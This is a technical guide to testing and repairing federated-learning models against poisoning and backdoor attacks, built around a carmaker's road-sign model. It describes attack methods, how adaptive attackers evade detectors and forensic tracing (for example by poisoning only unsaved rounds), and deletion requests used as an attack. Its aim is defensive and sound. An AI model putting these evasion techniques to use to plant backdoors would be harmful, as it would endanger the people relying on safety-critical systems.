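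Detectors can make poisoning worse. The repeated attack had a success rate of 84.2% against FLAME, higher than with no defence. In rounds with malicious nodes, only 4.1% of the updates FLAME rejected were malicious. Rejecting updates at random would have done better, because about 15% of the updates in those rounds were malicious. Each honest update that FLAME discarded gave the remaining malicious ones more weight.

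Dao and colleagues conclude that A3FL and IBA defeat every detector, but in their own table BackdoorIndicator held A3FL to 17.2%. BackdoorIndicator would still fail the carmaker's test, because it also rejected nearly all honest updates in rounds without an attack.

Defences that work against forged updates may also do little against backdoors. This table gives *SoK*'s results on handwritten digits, averaged over attacks, training algorithms and both ways of dividing the data. The last column covers label flipping and backdoors, including some attacks that also manipulate the update. DnC finds the direction in which updates differ most and discards those furthest along it.

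| Defence | Accuracy under untargeted forged updates | Success rate of label flipping and backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4% | 76.7% |
| Norm bounding | 77.9% | 75.6% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 72.5% | 42.4% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 29.1% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 22.2% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 18.8% |

Norm bounding raised accuracy under forged updates by 15 points but barely affected the backdoors. FLTrust did best against both attacks, using clean data on the server. Dao and colleagues object that holding such data contradicts the privacy guarantees of federated learning, but this matters little if the images come from the carmaker's own test cars.

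Every node took part in every round of *SoK*'s experiments, so the experiments resemble training across a consortium or a small fleet more than training a phone keyboard's model. The averages also don't show each defence's worst result. The carmaker should judge a defence by that result, because a real attacker would choose the attack that works best.

### Errors in the code

Published attack code may not test a defence reliably. Dao and colleagues found that most attacks in their review added the trigger after the software had adjusted the image's pixel values. A real trigger, such as a sticker on a sign, is present when the camera records the image, so the software adjusts the sticker's pixels too. Code that adds the trigger later can give it pixel values that no real sticker could produce.

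The official code for the A3FL attack allowed pixel values from −2 to 2, although Dao and colleagues say that only values from 0 to 1 were possible. The attack became much less effective when they corrected this. The code for another attack, 3DFed, contained a faulty copy of the DeepSight defence. This copy was much worse at detecting malicious updates, so 3DFed seemed better at evading DeepSight than it was.

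Such errors exaggerate the danger, but an error in the carmaker's own attack code could just as easily make a defence look safe. The carmaker can check for this by first running each attack without any defence. If the attack fails even then, its failure against the defence doesn't show that the defence works.

The operator may also have to write the defence. Of the 14 platforms covered in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, only IBM FL, Alibaba's FedScope and Flower offer robust aggregation. The survey lists eight of the 14 as suitable for real deployment, and only IBM FL and FedScope among those eight offer robust aggregation. IBM FL and Flower also offer secure aggregation, which doesn't work with the robust aggregation rule Krum. Because features that work separately may not work together, a test should run the complete system with the same settings it will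 have in deployment.

### An attacker who knows the defence

Known attacks mostly predate the defence under test, so passing them says little about an attacker who has studied it. The carmaker should give a separate team the server's code, its thresholds and any clean data it uses. The team can then proceed as follows:

1. Write the conditions under which the server accepts an update as part of the attack's training objective.
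2. Run a private copy of the server, and make the forged update more harmful until the copy starts to reject it or removes its effect.
3. Attack all the defences together. If the server filters updates and then fine-tunes the model, the backdoor has to survive both.
4. Repeat the attack with less information, such as without the thresholds or the honest updates.

Researchers disagree about how much information to give the team. Fenaux and colleagues let their attacker see every honest update. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* calls such access impractical, partly because an attacker who needs the honest updates has to wait for the slowest honest node before starting its own calculation, and may then miss the server's deadline.

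Both tests are useful. If a defence withstands an attacker who sees everything, the carmaker doesn't need to establish what a real attacker could see. If it fails that test but withstands an attacker who sees only the compromised cars' updates, it depends on keeping the honest cars' updates secret, so the carmaker would have to protect them as carefully as any other key part of the defence.

### Scoring an attack

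Many studies report a backdoor's success rate after the final round. This can mislead because the rate may swing widely from one round to the next, especially when learning the backdoor conflicts with learning the ordinary task. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* proposes using the last 10% of rounds instead. Let $T$ be the number of rounds, $L = T/10$, and $a_t$ the success rate after round $t$. The average and the spread are

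$$\mu = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=T-L+1}^{T} a_t,\qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=T-L+1}^{T}(a_t-\mu)^2}.$$

The paper calls $\sigma$ a variance, but the square root makes it a standard deviation. Its printed formulas also include one round too many. With 100 rounds, they add up 11 values and divide by 10, so an attack that always succeeded would score 110%. The version above corrects this.

Suppose two backdoor attacks have these success rates in the last 10 of 100 rounds:

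| Round | 91 | 92 | 93 | 94 | 95 | 96 | 97 | 98 | 99 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady attack | 68% | 70% | 72% | 70% | 68% | 72% | 70% | 70% | 72% | 68% |
| Erratic attack | 20% | 35% | 10% | 60% | 15% | 40% | 5% | 30% | 45% | 90% |

| | Final round | Average | Standard deviation | Variance (squared points) | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady attack | 68% | 70% | 1.5 points | 2.4 | 72% |
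| Erratic attack | 90% | 35% | 24.4 points | 595 | 90% |

The erratic attack looks stronger in the final round, but the steady attack is twice as successful on average. The steady attack would have worked more than half the time no matter which of those ten rounds the carmaker stopped training after, while the erratic attack would have done so after only two of them.

The average alone isn't a safe measure either, because a carmaker that released the model from round 100 would still ship a backdoor that works 90% of the time. Dao and colleagues report both the average success rate over the last 30 rounds of an attack and the highest rate in any round, and the two can differ widely. They tested a rule that reverses the server's step for updates it treats as malicious. Under this rule on CIFAR10, a fixed-patch backdoor had an average success rate of 11.3%, but its highest rate was 100%, and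 the rate stayed above 50% for 97 rounds after the attack ended.

For an untargeted attack, $a_t$ becomes the accuracy of a model trained without the attack minus that of the attacked model in the same round. For a backdoor, the tester should also record the average and spread of ordinary accuracy.

### Weaker attacks under realistic conditions

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* used these measures to test six backdoor attacks on image, text and tabular data. The server drew 10 of 100 nodes at random in each round, and between 1% and 10% of the nodes were malicious. The malicious nodes could not scale up their updates or see honest ones. In the realistic setting, the nodes also had uneven data, slower devices trained for less time, and some updates failed to arrive. The comparison setting had even data, equal devices and reliable connections.

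Several attacks that were close to 100% effective in the comparison setting became weaker or erratic in the realistic one. On Texas100, a tabular dataset, rare-input backdoors still worked well, but split triggers, model replacement and Neurotoxin had much lower success rates. On Purchase100, also tabular, the split trigger did well at one share of malicious nodes, but ordinary accuracy collapsed at that share, so an operator would probably have noticed. Several attacks remained strong on CIFAR10 and on two text datasets, IMDB film reviews and AGNews articles.

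More malicious nodes did not always make an attack stronger. The carmaker should therefore test several proportions of malicious nodes, up to the chosen maximum.

The study is a preprint that tests no defences and leaves out its incomplete results on untargeted attacks, so it doesn't show that poisoning is a minor risk. Its realistic setting also changes several conditions at once, so it is unclear which of them weakened the attacks. An attacker might adapt to some of these conditions, for instance by using only fast devices with good connections.

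### Repeated runs, and what a pass is worth

If an attack gets through in a share $q$ of runs, the chance that $n$ runs all miss it is $(1-q)^n$. For an attack that succeeds in one run out of five, five runs have a 33% chance of showing nothing. Conversely, if no run out of $n$ fails, the tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a defence never fails in 5 simulated runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. That limit falls to 9.5% after 30 runs without a failure and 1% after 300. Most operators can't run 300 full-sized simulations, but they may be able to run 30 small ones. The random seeds should change which vehicles are malicious as well as the model's starting parameters, because an attacker who controls the only cars in a region may do far more harm than one with the same number of cars in a large city.

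A pass is therefore evidence that the defence holds against the tested attacks, up to the tested share of malicious nodes, on data like the simulation's. An untested trigger or a better attack published later could still defeat it. A pass is also not evidence of protection against a hijacked software release that reaches every vehicle or a break-in at the server, unless the carmaker tested those separately.

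The test result also goes out of date. If the carmaker adds a new camera model, selects fewer vehicles per round or changes the server's step size, the honest updates change and the old thresholds may no longer fit. Each such change calls for at least a short retest. Between tests, engineers can watch for unexplained swings in accuracy from round to round, which accompanied several of the attacks in the realistic setting.

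## Tracing the source and repairing the model

A poisoned model can pass its tests and go into service. Suppose the carmaker then learns that several cars have read a stop sign with a yellow square on it as "speed limit 80". It could respond in this order:

1. Stop combining new updates, so that the attacker can't add to the damage.
2. Return the cars to an earlier model.
3. Preserve the misread images, the saved models and updates, the list of vehicles in each round and the software versions they ran. This includes switching off any automatic deletion.
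4. Find the vehicles responsible, and how the attacker reached them.
5. Repair the model.
6. Release the repaired model in stages.

Engineers can choose the earlier model by running the misread images through every saved version and taking the latest one that reads them all correctly. That version is only a temporary fix. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022) point out in *FedRecover* that the operator doesn't know in which round the attack began, so an earlier model may be poisoned too. The earlier model also lacks whatever the fleet has learned since, such as a new road sign.

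### From a misread sign to suspect vehicles

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, propose a method called FLForensics that starts from one misread image. During training, the server saves the shared model and every individual update in certain rounds, by default every tenth. After an incident it gives each vehicle $k$ a score:

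$$s_k = -\sum_{t\in\Omega_k}\alpha_t\,\nabla\ell(x,y;w_t)\cdot\Delta_k^t.$$

Here $x$ is the misread image, $y$ the wrong label, $\Omega_k$ the saved rounds in which the vehicle took part, and $\alpha_t$ the server's step size. Because $\ell$ measures the error against the wrong label, "speed limit 80", an update that made this label more likely scores above zero.

An honest car that is driven mainly on motorways also scores above zero, because training on its many images of speed-limit signs makes the model more likely to give that label to any input. The server therefore calculates a second score, $s'_k$, with the same label but a different image, which can be random pixels. The example below uses one saved round, a step size of 1 and a model with two parameters. The gradient is (−1, −0.5) for the misread sign and (0, −1) for the second image.

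| Vehicle | Update | $s$ | $s'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0 |
| Honest, mostly motorways | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Honest, mostly city streets | (0, −1) | −0.5 | −1.0 |

The server groups vehicles with similar pairs of scores and keeps the groups whose average $s$ is positive. It then flags each group whose ratio of $s'$ to $s$ is no higher than the overall ratio for the kept groups. With 20 malicious cars and 10 motorway cars, the overall ratio is 10/25, or 0.4. The malicious group's ratio is 0 and the motorway group's is 2, so the server flags only the malicious cars.

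Under this rule, the server blames somebody whenever any group has a positive score, even if nobody attacked, because the lowest ratio can never exceed the overall one. The carmaker should therefore first check whether the misreading is an ordinary mistake. Jia and colleagues use the same scores for this check, and treat the image as an ordinary mistake if every suspect group's ratio lies between 0.2 and 5. The check was right for 48 of 50 poisoned inputs and 49 of 50 ordinary errors. With a 2% error rate on ordinary errors, 1,000 of them would still lead to 20 needless investigations.

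### How far to trust the scores

The method comes with a proof that malicious nodes score at least as high on $s$ as honest nodes with few examples of the attacker's label, and that their gap $s'-s$ is no larger than any honest node's. The proof assumes that every node takes part in every saved round and that the error changes linearly near the current model. It also assumes that in each saved round, malicious updates favour the wrong answer at least as much as honest ones do, which comes close to assuming the result. The proof does not guarantee that the grouping step will separate malicious nodes from honest ones.

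The experiments are more persuasive. They covered five datasets and three attacks, with 20% of nodes malicious. FLForensics classified every node correctly in 11 of the 15 combinations and at least 95% in the other four. FLDetector, which looks for malicious nodes during training, classified at most 40% of nodes correctly on CIFAR10. The table shows how FLForensics did on CIFAR10 when the attacker varied the attack.

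| Attack | Malicious nodes missed | Honest nodes accused | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger, every round | 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| Trigger, each round with 50% probability | 10% | 1.3% | 54.5% |
| Trigger, each round with 20% probability | 35% | 1.3% | 20.0% |
| Trigger in random places | 30% | 0% | 10.2% |
| Trigger too small to work | 100% | 12.5% | 0.1% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that an attacker can escape only by weakening the attack. But they did not test an attacker who behaves honestly only in the rounds that the server saves. An attacker who knew the schedule could poison nine rounds out of ten and leave no trace in the records. The carmaker can make this harder by choosing the saved rounds at random and keeping the choice secret.

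FLForensics suits a fleet whose vehicles return often. If the server saves one round in ten, a phone that takes part in only two rounds has about a 19% chance of appearing in the records. The method also fails on untargeted attacks, because a misread image in such attacks is no different from any other input.

A high score identifies the node that introduced the error into the model, which may not be the attacker. If a billboard caused the error, the cars with high scores will be uncompromised ones that drove past it. Before accusing any owner, investigators should look for what the flagged cars have in common, such as a route, a depot or a software supplier.

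### Retraining and FedRecover

The most dependable repair is to exclude the flagged nodes and retrain from the beginning, but it is also the most demanding because every remaining node has to repeat its work. Repeating a run like the one for Google's Japanese keyboard model would take another 38 days, and some of the original data would be gone. Any malicious node that investigators missed can also attack again. In one of FLForensics's weaker cases, where it missed 2 of 20 malicious nodes, retraining reduced the attack success rate from 17.4% to 5.6%.

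FedRecover spares the nodes most of this work. The server keeps every model and update from the original training, then starts again without the flagged nodes and estimates what each remaining node would have sent:

$$\hat\Delta_k^t = \Delta_k^t + H_k^t(\hat w_t - w_t).$$

Here $w_t$ and $\Delta_k^t$ are the original model and update, $\hat w_t$ is the model in the new run, and $H_k^t$, as in FLDetector, estimates how the node's update changes with the model. Suppose that in one round a parameter was originally 0.50 and a vehicle sent an update of +0.04. If the parameter is 0.47 in the new run and $H_k^t$ is −1, the estimated update is +0.07.

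When Cao, Jia and colleagues replayed the old updates without correcting them, the resulting models did little better than random guessing. Estimates also drift, so the server requests real updates in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, the last five rounds, and whenever an estimate is abnormally large. Excluding the abnormal cases, the server needs real updates in about 222 of 2,000 rounds, a saving of 89%. In a test on handwritten digits with 40 of 100 nodes malicious, the measured saving was 88%. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 1%, the same as after full retraining.

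Later work still depends on such records. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) describes a scheme that divides recovery into windows. It uses real updates at the start and end of each window and estimates in between.

### Removing a node's past influence

Federated unlearning tries to remove a node's influence without repeating the whole training run. The simplest way is to subtract what the node contributed. *FedTrident* (2026), a study of models that classify road conditions, does this with one running total of updates per node.

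Subtracting an attacker's updates can make the model worse, because honest nodes may have already partly corrected for them. Suppose a parameter should be 0.50, an attacker raises it to 0.90, and honest nodes then bring it down to 0.60. Subtracting the attacker's 0.40 leaves 0.20, which is further from the right value than 0.60 was. The honest nodes then have to correct this new error through more training.

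Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, combine the two steps in a method called FAUN. The server averages each malicious node's last ten updates and uses a small clean dataset to find a nearby direction that would do even more harm. It removes that direction from the model over ten rounds, while the honest nodes keep training, and then lets them train for another 40. (The signs in the printed formulas are inconsistent, so anyone who reuses them should check that the step reverses the attack instead of repeating it.)

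FedEraser combines the length of each old update with the direction of a newly computed one. Crab speeds this up by using only selected rounds and nodes. The table shows their results for a backdoor in a digit-recognition model, where 6 of 20 nodes were malicious and all six were identified.

| Repair | Time | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| Full retraining | 406 s | 0.3% | 97.8% |
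| FedRecover | 744 s | 0.5% | 90.4% |
| FedEraser | 490 s | 1.1% | 91.8% |
| Crab | 338 s | 0.8% | 93.7% |
| FAUN | 124 s | 0.5% | 97.3% |

FedRecover took longer than retraining here, probably because it saves work for the nodes but adds work for the server, and the time measured in a simulation on one machine includes both. Its accuracy may have been lower because the nodes went through their data five times per round, whereas FedRecover's original tests used a single batch. On CIFAR10, FAUN reduced the attack success rate from 88.2% to 1.3%, compared with 0.2% after retraining. These results come from the inventors' own tests on small systems.

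Faster methods can leave the backdoor almost intact. In *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) estimate how the parameters would change if a node's data had never been there. On CIFAR10 this took 4 seconds and reduced a backdoor's success rate only from 84.4% to 71.4%. Retraining took 31 minutes and reduced it to 9.6%. (Some of that remainder may be harmless. If the test included images that really belonged to the attacker's class, a clean model would score about 10%.)

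Accuracy on ordinary images was nearly the same after both repairs, so measuring it would not have revealed the difference between them. In a separate test of the fast method without a backdoor, an attempt to tell whether the model had trained on the removed data did no better than chance. A method can therefore pass a privacy test for forgetting and still be a poor repair. The fast method also relies on the affected node to calculate its own removal, which is reasonable when the node belongs to a customer who wants data deleted, but not when it belongs to an attacker.

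### Fine-tuning and pruning

The carmaker can also repair the model by fine-tuning it on clean images on its own servers, without involving the fleet. In Cao and colleagues' digit-recognition test, fine-tuning needed about 1,000 clean examples to match FedRecover, and did much worse when the mix of digits in those examples differed from the mix in the training data. In Fenaux and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning alone failed against even a single malicious node.

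Pruning removes parts of a network that seem to serve the backdoor, such as those that stay inactive on clean images. These parts may also recognise rare signs, so a pruned model needs further training and a test on unusual inputs. *FedUP* (2025) uses pruning to remove malicious nodes' influence and compares the number of rounds needed to restore performance with full retraining. Its experiments have 5 to 20 nodes, which is closer to a small drone fleet than to a national fleet of cars.

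For a safety-critical model, fine-tuning is best used as a stopgap while retraining or FedRecover runs. If the carmaker already trains a separate model for each permanent group of vehicles and combines their predictions by vote, it needs to retrain only the models for the affected groups.

### What the records cost

Consider 1,000 rounds with 100 nodes per round and a model of 10 million parameters, each stored in 4 bytes. Keeping every update takes

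$$1{,}000\times100\times10{,}000{,}000\times4\ \text{bytes}=4\times10^{12}\ \text{bytes},$$

or 4 terabytes. The 1,000 shared models add only 40 gigabytes. The methods differ in how much of this they need:

| Method | What the server keeps | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| FedRecover | Every update and model | About 4 TB |
| FLForensics | Every tenth round | About 400 GB |
| *FedTrident* | One running total per node | 4 GB for 100 nodes that always return; 4 TB for 100,000 that each take part once |
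| FAUN | The last ten rounds of updates | 40 GB |

FAUN's short window excludes attackers who left before the last ten rounds. The full archive, however, grows quickly in large systems. Cao and colleagues estimate that it would need 100 terabytes for a million nodes that each take part in 100 rounds, even with a fairly small image model.

Storage is often a smaller obstacle than privacy. Secure aggregation hides individual client updates from the server, so the server cannot archive them for FLForensics, FedRecover or FedTrident. Without secure aggregation, the server can keep these updates, but the archive becomes a target for anyone who breaks in after training, as both Cao and colleagues and Jia and colleagues acknowledge.

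*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* lists nine industry platforms, five of which do not offer secure aggregation. Three of those five offer other cryptography that may also hide updates, so an operator can't assume that records of updates will be available.

Several approaches could partly resolve the conflict. Sealed hardware could hold the archive and run only an approved tracing program. Secure aggregation within small groups would let investigators narrow the search to a group. Vehicles could store their own updates and give the server a cryptographic commitment to them, though a malicious vehicle could refuse to hand its updates over. *PDLRecover* (2025) has nodes compute their contributions to the repair privately and reconstructs only the combined result, but it leaves reducing the need for historical data to future work.

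### Deletion requests as an attack

Privacy law can require an operator to delete a person's data on request, and an attacker can exploit this. *BadFU* (2025) describes an attack in which malicious nodes train on poisoned examples together with camouflage examples that mask the backdoor. The model behaves normally until the attacker asks the operator to unlearn the camouflage examples. After the request, the attack success rate rose from 14.7% to 85.6% with one unlearning method and exceeded 60% with another.

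A more exact unlearning method would not solve this, because a model retrained without the camouflage would still learn from the poison. Removing everything the node contributed would work better, unless the attacker put the poison and the camouflage on different nodes. *FedMUA* (2025) likewise finds that malicious unlearning requests can be used for targeted attacks on federated models, and notes that most earlier research on the problem concerned central training. The carmaker should therefore treat every unlearned model as a new release and repeat its backdoor tests.

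### The same incident in central training

If the carmaker had trained centrally, it could search for the poisoned images instead of the vehicles that sent them. Jia and colleagues adapted FLForensics to score single examples and tested it on 20,431 images, a tenth of them poisoned. An older tracing method found all the poisoned images but also flagged 18.9% of the clean ones, or about 3,500. FLForensics missed 0.5% of the poisoned images but flagged only 0.8% of the clean ones, or about 150. An engineer can look through the flagged images, delete those with yellow squares and retrain.

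A central developer also needs far smaller records, because it can recalculate any example's effect from the data and a saved model. If it still has the data, the 40 gigabytes of models in the storage example would be enough.

For a large language model, both the search and the retraining can be impractical. Scoring every document with one saved model takes about as much computing as training once through the text, so using ten saved models would take ten times as much. If investigators know the trigger phrase, an ordinary text search takes much less computing, but the developer still has to retrain the model after removing the documents it finds. A developer who trained on web images may also find that some have changed or disappeared since. If the developer has published the model, nobody can recall the copies that others have downloaded.

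### Releasing the repaired model

Before release, engineers should test the repaired model on the misread images and on variations of them, including some with only one piece of the trigger, since a single piece may be enough to cause the error. The model can then go to company test cars, then to a small share of the fleet, and finally to the rest. If a fault affects one car in 1,000, a trial on 3,000 randomly chosen cars has a 95% chance of including at least one that shows it. The trial should cover every region and camera type, and each car should keep the previous model so that it can switch back quickly.

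A staged release is likely to reveal ordinary damage from the repair, such as a lost ability to read signs in snow. It is unlikely to reveal a surviving backdoor, because the attacker may not show the trigger to any of the trial cars. The carmaker should also keep new updates switched off until it has closed the route the attacker used. If a depot technician altered the software on 40 vans, banning those vans won't protect the new model, because the technician could alter others.
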